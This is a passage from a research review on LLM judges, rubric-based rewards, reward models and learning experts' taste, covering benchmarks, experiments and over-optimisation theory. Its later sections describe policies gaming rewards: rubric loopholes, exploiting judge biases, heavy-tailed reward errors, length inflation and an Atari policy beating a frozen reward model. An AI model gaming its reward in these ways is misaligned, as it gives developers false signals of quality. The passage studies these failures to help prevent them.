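Predicting expert taste is a harder test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced AI safety researcher would prefer. Nobody can look up the right answer because the proposed experiments haven't been run, and researchers often find it hard to explain why one idea seems more promising than another.

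An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part, and four of them judged the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Each researcher then discussed disagreements with one partner and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

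To find out whether the scores reflected anything more than one person's view, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. For proposals on the same question, they agreed this often:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
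| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. Agreement remained low overall after discussion. It improved only for confident judgements, to 68%, based on just 65 comparisons. Discussion may have helped researchers work out which of their opinions deserved confidence, rather than bringing their opinions closer together.

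Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why people disagreed. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct these mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. The simple ceiling calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, which doesn't fit researchers who want different things from a proposal.

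For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements made after discussion, with a gap of at least two points between the two scores. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

The more common way to estimate how well a person would do on these pairs needs another researcher who scored both proposals. Most pairs combine proposals on different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues instead took one score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. The higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark's choice 77% of the time. The more common method gave 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

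The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The other 18 did no better than chance, within a margin of error of about 10 points either way for each model. The human estimate is also uncertain, since it rests on 85 pairs that share many of the same proposals. With 19 models and a test this short, one model could easily score close to 60% by luck. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky.

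Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with proposals on different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18 pairs, the models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points.

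General ability does not seem to be enough to do well on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on this test.

Baig and colleagues prompted these models with the same written criteria as the human judges but did not train them on the judges' choices, so none of them was a reward model for the researchers. In one variation, the prompt also included examples of past judgements. This helped some models and made others worse, and the models' explanations suggest that they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. TASTE is therefore good evidence that a capable model doesn't already have researchers' taste before it is trained on their choices. It doesn't show how much of that taste a model could learn from several thousand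 comparisons.

The comparison also slightly favors the people, because the researchers who reached 77% had discussed each proposal with a colleague, while each model judged alone.

### A judge's threshold and a judge's eye

Prompted models have another weakness that doesn't show up in comparisons. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether a proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the paper's reviews, using only papers whose reviewers had broadly agreed about the methods.

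With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. When a stricter prompt told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but they also rejected most of the sound ones:

| | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict prompt | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

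The strict prompt changed how readily the models approved proposals, but on average it did not make them better at telling good proposals from bad ones, so the last column hardly changes. GPT-5.4, an extreme case, rejected 65% of the unsound proposals under the ordinary prompt and every proposal, sound or unsound, under the strict one. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, did better with the strict prompt.

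The reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, so they may have known about problems that the proposals didn't reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The models in this study are no longer the newest, and the TASTE results are a better guide to recent ones.

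A model that approves too many answers can still be useful for comparing two answers, because the bias raises both scores and cancels out. Before developers use a model to decide whether any answer is good enough, they need to set its threshold against human judgements.

### Good taste by a different standard

When a model disagrees with researchers, it may be judging the research badly, or it may only be failing to predict what researchers prefer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring research taste on results. The AI model designs experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

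Opus 5, an earlier model in the same series, was close to chance on TASTE. The two results are compatible because choosing the next experiment and choosing a project are different skills. The difference still shows why agreement with raters and success at the underlying task need separate tests. Only agreement can be tested for the proposals in TASTE, and the same is true for a rater's values.

### Learning one scientist's taste

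In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on individual researchers' choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals, and the system then had to predict their choices on 10 new pairs.

Fifteen comparisons are far too few to train a reward model from scratch, so the system starts with a general one. A language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The general model predicts which of two proposals researchers in general would prefer, using a weighted sum of the differences in their scores, adjusted by a few rules. Its training labels came from a panel of language models that were also given the outcome of the research. The system then uses the 15 comparisons to adjust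 the weights for one person, and adds a personal rule if the rule improves predictions of that person's earlier choices.

This resembles the old method of judgemental bootstrapping. Somebody has already named the cues, so the comparisons are needed only to estimate the weights and identify a few exceptions.

The system scored 0.693 on a measure that counts a prediction only if it is right whichever proposal comes first, and that gives more weight to pairs where the researcher was confident. A method that picked a proposal at random from each pair and kept that pick when the order changed would score about 0.5. A language model given all 15 comparisons in its prompt and asked to predict the next choice scored 0.479, and the best of the other trained methods scored 0.642.

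But the general model already scored 0.680 before it had learned from any of a researcher's own choices, so most of this success did not depend on knowing the individual. Learning from those choices added 0.013, which is roughly one more correct prediction across the 70 test pairs for all seven researchers. This small gain came from the personal rules, since adjusting the weights alone did not improve predictions for these researchers.

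In another experiment, which used a smaller language model, the individual comparisons made more difference. The score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.648 with 13, then fell to 0.613 with all 15. Fan and colleagues also describe two researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no general model could predict both researchers' choices. The system predicted more of these choices correctly when it had personal rules as well as personal weights.

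So it seems possible to learn something about one person's taste from a handful of comparisons, but the evidence for this is still thin. Seven people with ten test pairs each can't show much about how far the method would go with more data. (Other groups have trained models on journal tiers or citation counts, which are plentiful but record how a whole field received a paper.)

### A test for replacing a rater

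In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of whether a model agrees with human raters closely enough to stand in for one. The model passes if it represents the group of raters about as well as one of its members does.

The test needs at least three people who have judged the same items. The researcher sets one of them aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. If they do equally well, both get credit. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which rater $j$ does at least as well as the model. The model beats rater $j$ if the data show, with statistical significance, that

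$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers, because experts' time costs more. The researcher repeats the test for every rater, correcting for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

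Suppose three people have judged 100 pairs of answers, and the model makes the same choice as the first rater on 60. On the other 40, the remaining two raters both agree with the first rater 18 times, both agree with the model 12 times, and split 10 times. The model gets credit for 60 + 10 + 12 = 82 pairs and the first rater for 60 + 10 + 18 = 88. The model is 0.06 behind, with a standard error of about 0.05. That is clearly good enough to replace an expert, for whom the allowance is 0.2. It isn't good enough to replace a crowd worker who made the same choices, because the allowance is then 0.1 and the true gap could well be larger.

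That is defensible as a statement about costs, but it means that models can pass at different levels of quality. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models on ten datasets. Some models passed on some datasets and failed on others, so a developer has to run the test again for each new task.

The test is least informative when raters hardly agree. In TASTE, researchers agreed with outsiders 53% of the time before discussion. A model that guessed at random would agree with them 50% of the time, only 0.03 less, so it would probably pass with an allowance of 0.2 and 100 pairs. It would be almost as good as one of the researchers at predicting the others, but only because the researchers themselves did little better than chance.

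The test also cannot be used for one person's values, because it uses the other raters as its standard. A rater with unusual tastes would look like a bad rater, and a model that always sided with the majority would easily beat them. For a single person, the natural comparison is with the answers that person gives when asked again.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Even an imperfect model might reduce the number of human labels a developer needs. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new policy's answers a rater would accept. The rater could label 1,000 answers. Or a model could label a very large number, and the rater could label a few hundred of those to estimate the model's average error. Subtracting that error from the model's estimate removes its bias.

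*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the answers of the model it evaluates, no method of correcting those verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the rater's. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the developer needs

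$$n_{\text{with judge}} = (1-\rho^2)\,n_{\text{without}}$$

human labels for the same precision. To halve the number, $\rho^2$ has to reach 0.5, which means a correlation of about 0.71.

High accuracy does not guarantee a correlation that high when nearly all the answers are good. Suppose the rater would accept 90% of the policy's answers and the judge is right about 90% of them. A judge that accepted everything would be just as accurate but would give the developer no information. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 answers in every 100 and wrongly rejects another 5, $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, and the developer still needs about 800 labels instead of 1,000. In the best case at this accuracy, the judge rejects all 10 bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 good ones, so $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the developer needs about 560 labels.

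In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the limit allows. The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the policy, as can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing it. It applies most often to the newest and strongest policies, because developers may have no better model to judge them.

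## Experiments comparing written criteria with learned judgement

If raters could write down their standards, a developer could give the text to a language model and skip most of the comparisons. A 2026 study compared written criteria with learning from past decisions in eight social sciences. A language model reduced each published paper to a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. The task was to place each pitch in one of four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair or limited) according to the standing of the journal that had published the paper.

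The most detailed results are for management, where the test used 30 pitches from each tier. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four language models on other pitches labelled only with their tier. They gave eleven leading general-purpose models a written rubric instead of examples. The rubric, which they had derived from experts, defined each tier by novelty and usefulness. They also showed criteria to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and to 174 junior researchers, and asked them to rate the ideas.

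| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Weakest fine-tuned model (GPT-4.1) | 55.0% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Models trained to write out their reasoning | 40.3% |
| Best general-purpose model with the rubric (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Average of the 11 general-purpose models with the rubric | 31.1% |
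| Guessing | 25.0% |

The majority votes leave out ties, so the experts' figure covers only 89 of the 120 pitches. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned model scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while general-purpose models stayed fairly close to chance. The researchers conclude that a field's publication record contains a tacit standard, which models can learn from outcomes but not from written instructions.

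### Grading needs a threshold, comparing does not

The gap was much smaller when models chose between two management pitches. On 300 pairs, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini's margin over guessing was 46% of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's when they graded single pitches and 80% when they compared two.

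A judge whose thresholds are too generous can grade pitches wrongly and still compare them correctly. For example, a judge might rank every pitch perfectly but call limited pitches fair, fair ones strong and strong ones exceptional. Only the exceptional pitches would get the right grade, so the judge would score 25%, no better than guessing, despite getting every comparison right. Some of the general-purpose models had this kind of problem. Six of the 11 never called a pitch limited, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier.

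The experts seem to have shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drawn the boundaries between tiers in different places. Their agreement on exact tiers was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

Thousands of graded examples show how meaningful a contribution must be to earn a given grade, which a rubric's phrase "meaningful contributions" leaves undefined. This advantage has little to do with taste. Stating in the prompt that each tier held a quarter of the pitches might have narrowed the gap. The 8-point improvement in GPT-4.1's comparisons is a better measure of what it learned about quality from fine-tuning, though it may have learned about journals instead.

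### Was the standard impossible to write down?

The rubric came from experts, and experts who judged the pitches themselves were right only 36% of the time, so a model following their criteria was unlikely to do much better. The result suggests that the experts' stated criteria don't capture what separates these journals, but it doesn't show that nobody could write down criteria that do. To test that, someone would have to study the same training pitches as the fine-tuned models, describe what distinguishes the tiers, and give that description to a general-purpose model.

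The models trained to reason in writing offer a fairer comparison, because they also learned from publication outcomes. They earned full reward for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring one, and nothing if their reasoning pointed to a different tier from their final answer. Their accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 55.0% for the weakest fine-tuned model. The researchers see a parallel with the jam experiment, in which students who wrote down their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. But the gap could come from either the written reasoning or the training method, since fine-tuning gives a model the right answer every time, while reinforcement learning only rewards it for its own attempts. When the reasoning and the answer agreed, accuracy came close to that of the fine-tuned models.

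It is also unclear how much of what the fine-tuned models learned was about quality. *Leadership Quarterly* is in the "fair" tier, so a pitch about leadership is more likely to be fair. *Academy of Management Review*, which publishes theory, is in the top tier, so a pitch that mentions no data has a good chance of being exceptional. Anyone could write down these two rules. The researchers reply that untrained models would have done better than chance if such surface cues were enough, but an untrained model has no way of knowing which cues go with which tier.

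Their other tests give mixed evidence. When they shortened the pitches to 40–60 words, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it wasn't relying much on the details, but the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to management or its journals.

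The biggest problem is that the survey asked experts how good each idea was, but the researchers then marked them on whether their answers matched the journal's tier. An editor who rates an idea highly is therefore marked wrong if it ended up in a minor journal. Publication also depends on how well the authors carried out and wrote up the study, which the pitches leave out. The fine-tuned models predict journal tiers better than experts do, but this doesn't show that they could replace the experts' judgement of ideas. Dawes made a similar point about the clinicians' models, whose success didn't show that they had captured the clinicians' expertise. A test of replacement would have to measure how well models predict what the experts themselves prefer, as TASTE did for research proposals. Because the models averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, the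 researchers suggest using them to sort submissions, but don't propose replacing reviewers.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Written criteria have done better in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions in medicine and science as follows:

1. A stronger language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric for that question, with seven or eight criteria on average. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
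2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. Another language model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A formula turns these decisions into one number per answer.
5. Training makes answers that score above the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely.

The formula is a weighted share of the criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

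where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise. One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but correcting the problem that fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Suppose the policy does the sum correctly and recommends all 780:

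| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the working, then adjusts the dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the condition calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
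| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The answer scores 1.7 out of 5.3, a reward of 0.32. If the 16 answers average 0.20, training will make this dangerous answer more likely, because its reward is above that average.

In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better overall than the formula. Gunjal and colleagues tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that marks answers by criteria from physicians:

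| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Writing the criteria first raised the score by about eight points, even when the rubric's author had no reference answer. The gain doesn't come only from a stronger model's knowledge, because rubrics written by a model as small as the policy led to a similar score, 31.9%. In a separate test, the importance labels made little difference, with the policy scoring 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. This is similar to Dawes's success with equal weights.

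These results probably overstate the benefit of rubrics somewhat, since HealthBench itself scores answers by rubric and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing. On a multiple-choice science test, which isn't scored by rubric, training with rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 7% over training on scores given without a rubric. The experiment shows that a rubric improves a prompted judge, but it didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on people's choices.

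### Judging stories one criterion at a time

Fiction is closer than medicine to the case of a rater who can't explain their values, since doctors can say what a good answer about bicarbonate should contain. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with two changes to the method.

The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character. A story that beats five of the other seven on plot gets a reward of 5/7 for plot. The rubric gains a new criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion carries half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half.

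Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of responses and preferred the trained model's to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. To find out which change mattered, Motwani and colleagues used FictionBench, a benchmark on which GPT-5.2 picks the better of two stories:

| | Judge marks each story | Judge compares stories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
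| Rubric grows during training | 55.7% | 73.9% |

The figures are win rates against the starting model. Most of the improvement came from comparing answers. On HealthBench, the growing rubric helped more, and comparing added little to it. The gain over the starting model was 14.6% with comparisons and 13.4% with marks. Motwani and colleagues suggest that there is less need to compare answers on questions like whether an answer lists all the side effects, which can be judged fairly clearly from one answer alone. *UniCreative* (2026) also recommends comparing for creative writing. Marks and comparisons can disagree. On another writing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the trained model a slightly lower average mark than the starting model (40.0 against 40.8), but preferred the trained model in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

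So some of what makes a story better can be put into words, if the judge already has some taste. A criterion such as "Does the story have a clear plot structure?" still leaves much to the judge. The starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and its sense of a good plot may come partly from earlier human feedback. The annotators also compared the trained model only with its starting point, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have preferred a policy trained on readers' choices.

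### Extracting written criteria from choices

A developer can also work backwards from a rater's choices to criteria that would explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. The name refers to constitutional AI, a method in which a model gives feedback according to written principles, called a constitution. Their procedure has five steps:

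1. A language model looks at each pair of answers and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, saying which answer the principle favours or that it isn't relevant.
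5. The software discards principles that are seldom relevant or don't help, and keeps the ones with the largest surplus of right over wrong predictions.

Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 pairs of answers, then tested them by having the language model GPT-4o use them to judge another 65 pairs. On ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them, since it could already predict roughly what people like. The researchers therefore reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them.

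This shows that written principles can give a judge information about choices it would otherwise disagree with. But reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have given about 73%, so the list conveyed the new standard less well than the single instruction "pick the worse answer" would have if GPT-4o had followed it perfectly. Using 324 pairs instead of 65 didn't help (61%, against 34% without principles).

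Findeis and colleagues also extracted three principles for each of two users, from only 9 and 12 choices. Each list improved predictions of its own user's choices but did not work well for the other's. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so the lists may reflect chance patterns in those choices. With this little data, a fine-tuned reward model did worse than the principles. They expect that a reward model with plenty of data might do better, because a short list leaves out much of what affects a decision.

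A principle can predict a rater's choices without being the reason for them. One extracted principle was to prefer the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It correctly predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to in two large datasets, though presumably few raters would endorse it. A written list has a practical advantage over a reward model here, because a developer can read the list and delete that principle. The same preference for length is harder to find and remove inside a neural network.

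Later methods also train the model that writes the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes models that write a new rubric for each research question. When training rewarded rubrics that agreed with people's choices between reports, the rubrics predicted about 65% of choices held back for testing. When the reward came from a language model's assessment of the rubrics instead, they predicted 61%. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) adds a check to rubrics for judging generated images. A second model must recover the original choice from the rubric, and if it fails, the rubric is revised or discarded. Both methods produce written criteria, but they derive them from comparisons, so they still need the rater.

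### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of written criteria and learned judgement. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues collected real requests to chatbots and had a language model write a checklist for each one. For "Translate to Spanish", the checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. A large language model scored both against the checklist, helped by small programs on points that code can check, such as whether a word appears. Qwen then learned to favour the higher-scoring answer.

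For comparison, they repeated the training with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choosing the better answer instead:

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting rules) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
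| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

Checklists did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether an answer does what the user asked. Skywork, a reward model, did best on the last two, where a language model judges which of two answers is better overall. Its lead on AlpacaEval falls from 8.6 points to 4.4 after a correction for length, so longer answers explain about half of it. The paper's title is too strong, because although checklists were the only method that improved every benchmark, the reward model did better where the judgement was most open-ended.

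An example from the paper suggests why. When asked for a sentence containing "dense", the policy wrote two sentences about forests. The checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. Viswanathan and colleagues regard Skywork as too sensitive, which seems right if the user only wanted the word used correctly. But a reader might well have preferred one sentence to the other, and a checklist that covers only the word and the grammar can't measure that preference.

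Skywork also picked the right answer more often than checklists did on RewardBench, by 89.9% to 80.7% on the hardest chat questions and by 93.0% to 71.4% on safety questions. Yet a policy trained with Skywork followed instructions less well than one trained with checklists.

These results don't show whether written criteria or a learned reward model better captures one person's taste. The reward models were trained on general preference data, and the checklists were written by a language model, not the eventual judge. *LitBench* comes closer to testing taste. Its reward models, trained on readers' votes, predicted those votes better than prompted language models did, but the prompted models were only asked which story they preferred and had no detailed criteria to follow. For a fair comparison, researchers could train a reward model on half of the choices made by one group of readers, write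 the best possible rubric from the same half, train a policy on each, and have those readers compare the stories.

### How policies game a rubric

A policy can meet every criterion and still write a bad answer. Viswanathan and colleagues found that early versions of their policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Such an overview could presumably meet many criteria by mentioning each topic. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

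Adding criteria helps only with faults that somebody has noticed. In the fiction experiments, a policy trained on scores from a fixed rubric earned steadily higher rewards, but its win rate against the starting model no longer improved consistently. Some of its stories contained repeated phrases or stray words in other languages. Motwani and colleagues also trained policies on one criterion each. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, so they add a new criterion at that point.

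The way points are added up can create loopholes too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common formula in which an answer earns points for having good features and for lacking bad ones. If 40% of the weight is on bad features, a blank page scores 0.4, which may be more than a serious attempt with several mistakes would get.

Other failures come from the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a medical policy trained with rubrics, and compares its answers with those of the untrained model according to two judges. One belongs to the same family of models as the judge used in training:

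| Change after training | Judge from the training judge's family | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +17.7 points | +5.5 points |
| Physicians' criteria | −8.2 points | −28.1 points |

Both judges found that the answers covered more but met fewer of the physicians' criteria. The related judge saw a much larger gain in coverage and a much smaller drop in criteria met. It marked 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria as met when DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked them as unmet for the untrained model's answers, and about 45% for the trained policy's. Training had apparently made the policy better at writing answers that satisfied a related judge but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

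In real training it is hard to tell which of a judge's weaknesses a policy has found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore give the judge known biases so that they can see when the policy starts to exploit them. They distinguish how easily a policy discovers a bias from how much it can gain by exploiting it.

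One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves the rubric as written but randomly varies which criteria count during training, so that the policy can't settle on one fixed set. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. When Motwani and colleagues randomly dropped criteria in their own experiments, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another writing benchmark.

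## Theory and simulations of training against an imperfect reward model

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favor answers with high scores. Some answers score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The harm from overrated answers depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes, and the simplest case is fairly reassuring.

### Selecting on error

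Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true value plus an independent random error, and that the value and the error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly. If we draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, its score will average about 3.5, but its true value will average only about 1.8, and the rest is error. A perfect scorer would pick an answer with an average true value of 2.5.

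Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If $V$ is the true value, $X$ the error and $u$ the score, and both averages are zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, an answer is worth half its score on average. To find an answer worth 2.5, the developer would have to draw about 3,000 answers instead of 100. The true value keeps rising as the developer draws more answers, though more slowly than the score, so errors of this kind can't cause over-optimisation, in which the true value starts to fall.

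### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring result depends on large errors being very rare. With normal errors, answers that score 10 or more are worth about 5 on average. If the chance of an error larger than $x$ instead falls in proportion to $1/x^3$, answers scoring 10 or more are worth about 0.3 on average, and answers scoring 100 or more about 0.03. An extreme score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer with a moderate error, so the answers with the highest scores are almost no better than average.

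Distributions like this are called heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

For example, suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds $x$ is exactly $1/x^3$, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy could give such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the starting model. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 answers, it would gain the same 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The KL penalty would be small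 for both policies, although neither gives better answers than the starting model.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which case is closer to practice. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an unusually high score. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13 nats.

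So these two models didn't seem to have the dangerous kind of error. But both are small by current standards, and the search could have missed a huge error. Kwa and colleagues also think independence probably fails in practice, so their positive theorem doesn't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### When errors follow a pattern

Errors that depend on the answer itself can make the true value fall even if none is extreme. Suppose the value of an answer of $L$ hundred words is $10L - L^2$. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are worth 9, 16 and 21. The value peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000.

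If all the training answers have 100 to 300 words, a reward model that adds 6 points per hundred words ranks every pair correctly. A policy trained on its scores will improve until its answers reach 500 words, but it will keep making them longer. At 1,200 words, its answers score 42 points higher than at 500, while their value has fallen from 25 to −24.

Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, and report that policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. A related failure occurs if length and quality are only correlated in the training data, perhaps because well-informed writers have more to say. Selecting for length then makes answers longer without making them better.

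### A large model in place of the rater

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a new policy from scratch on an Atari game, using a finished reward model that they no longer updated. The policy's score from the reward model kept rising, but its score in the game plummeted.

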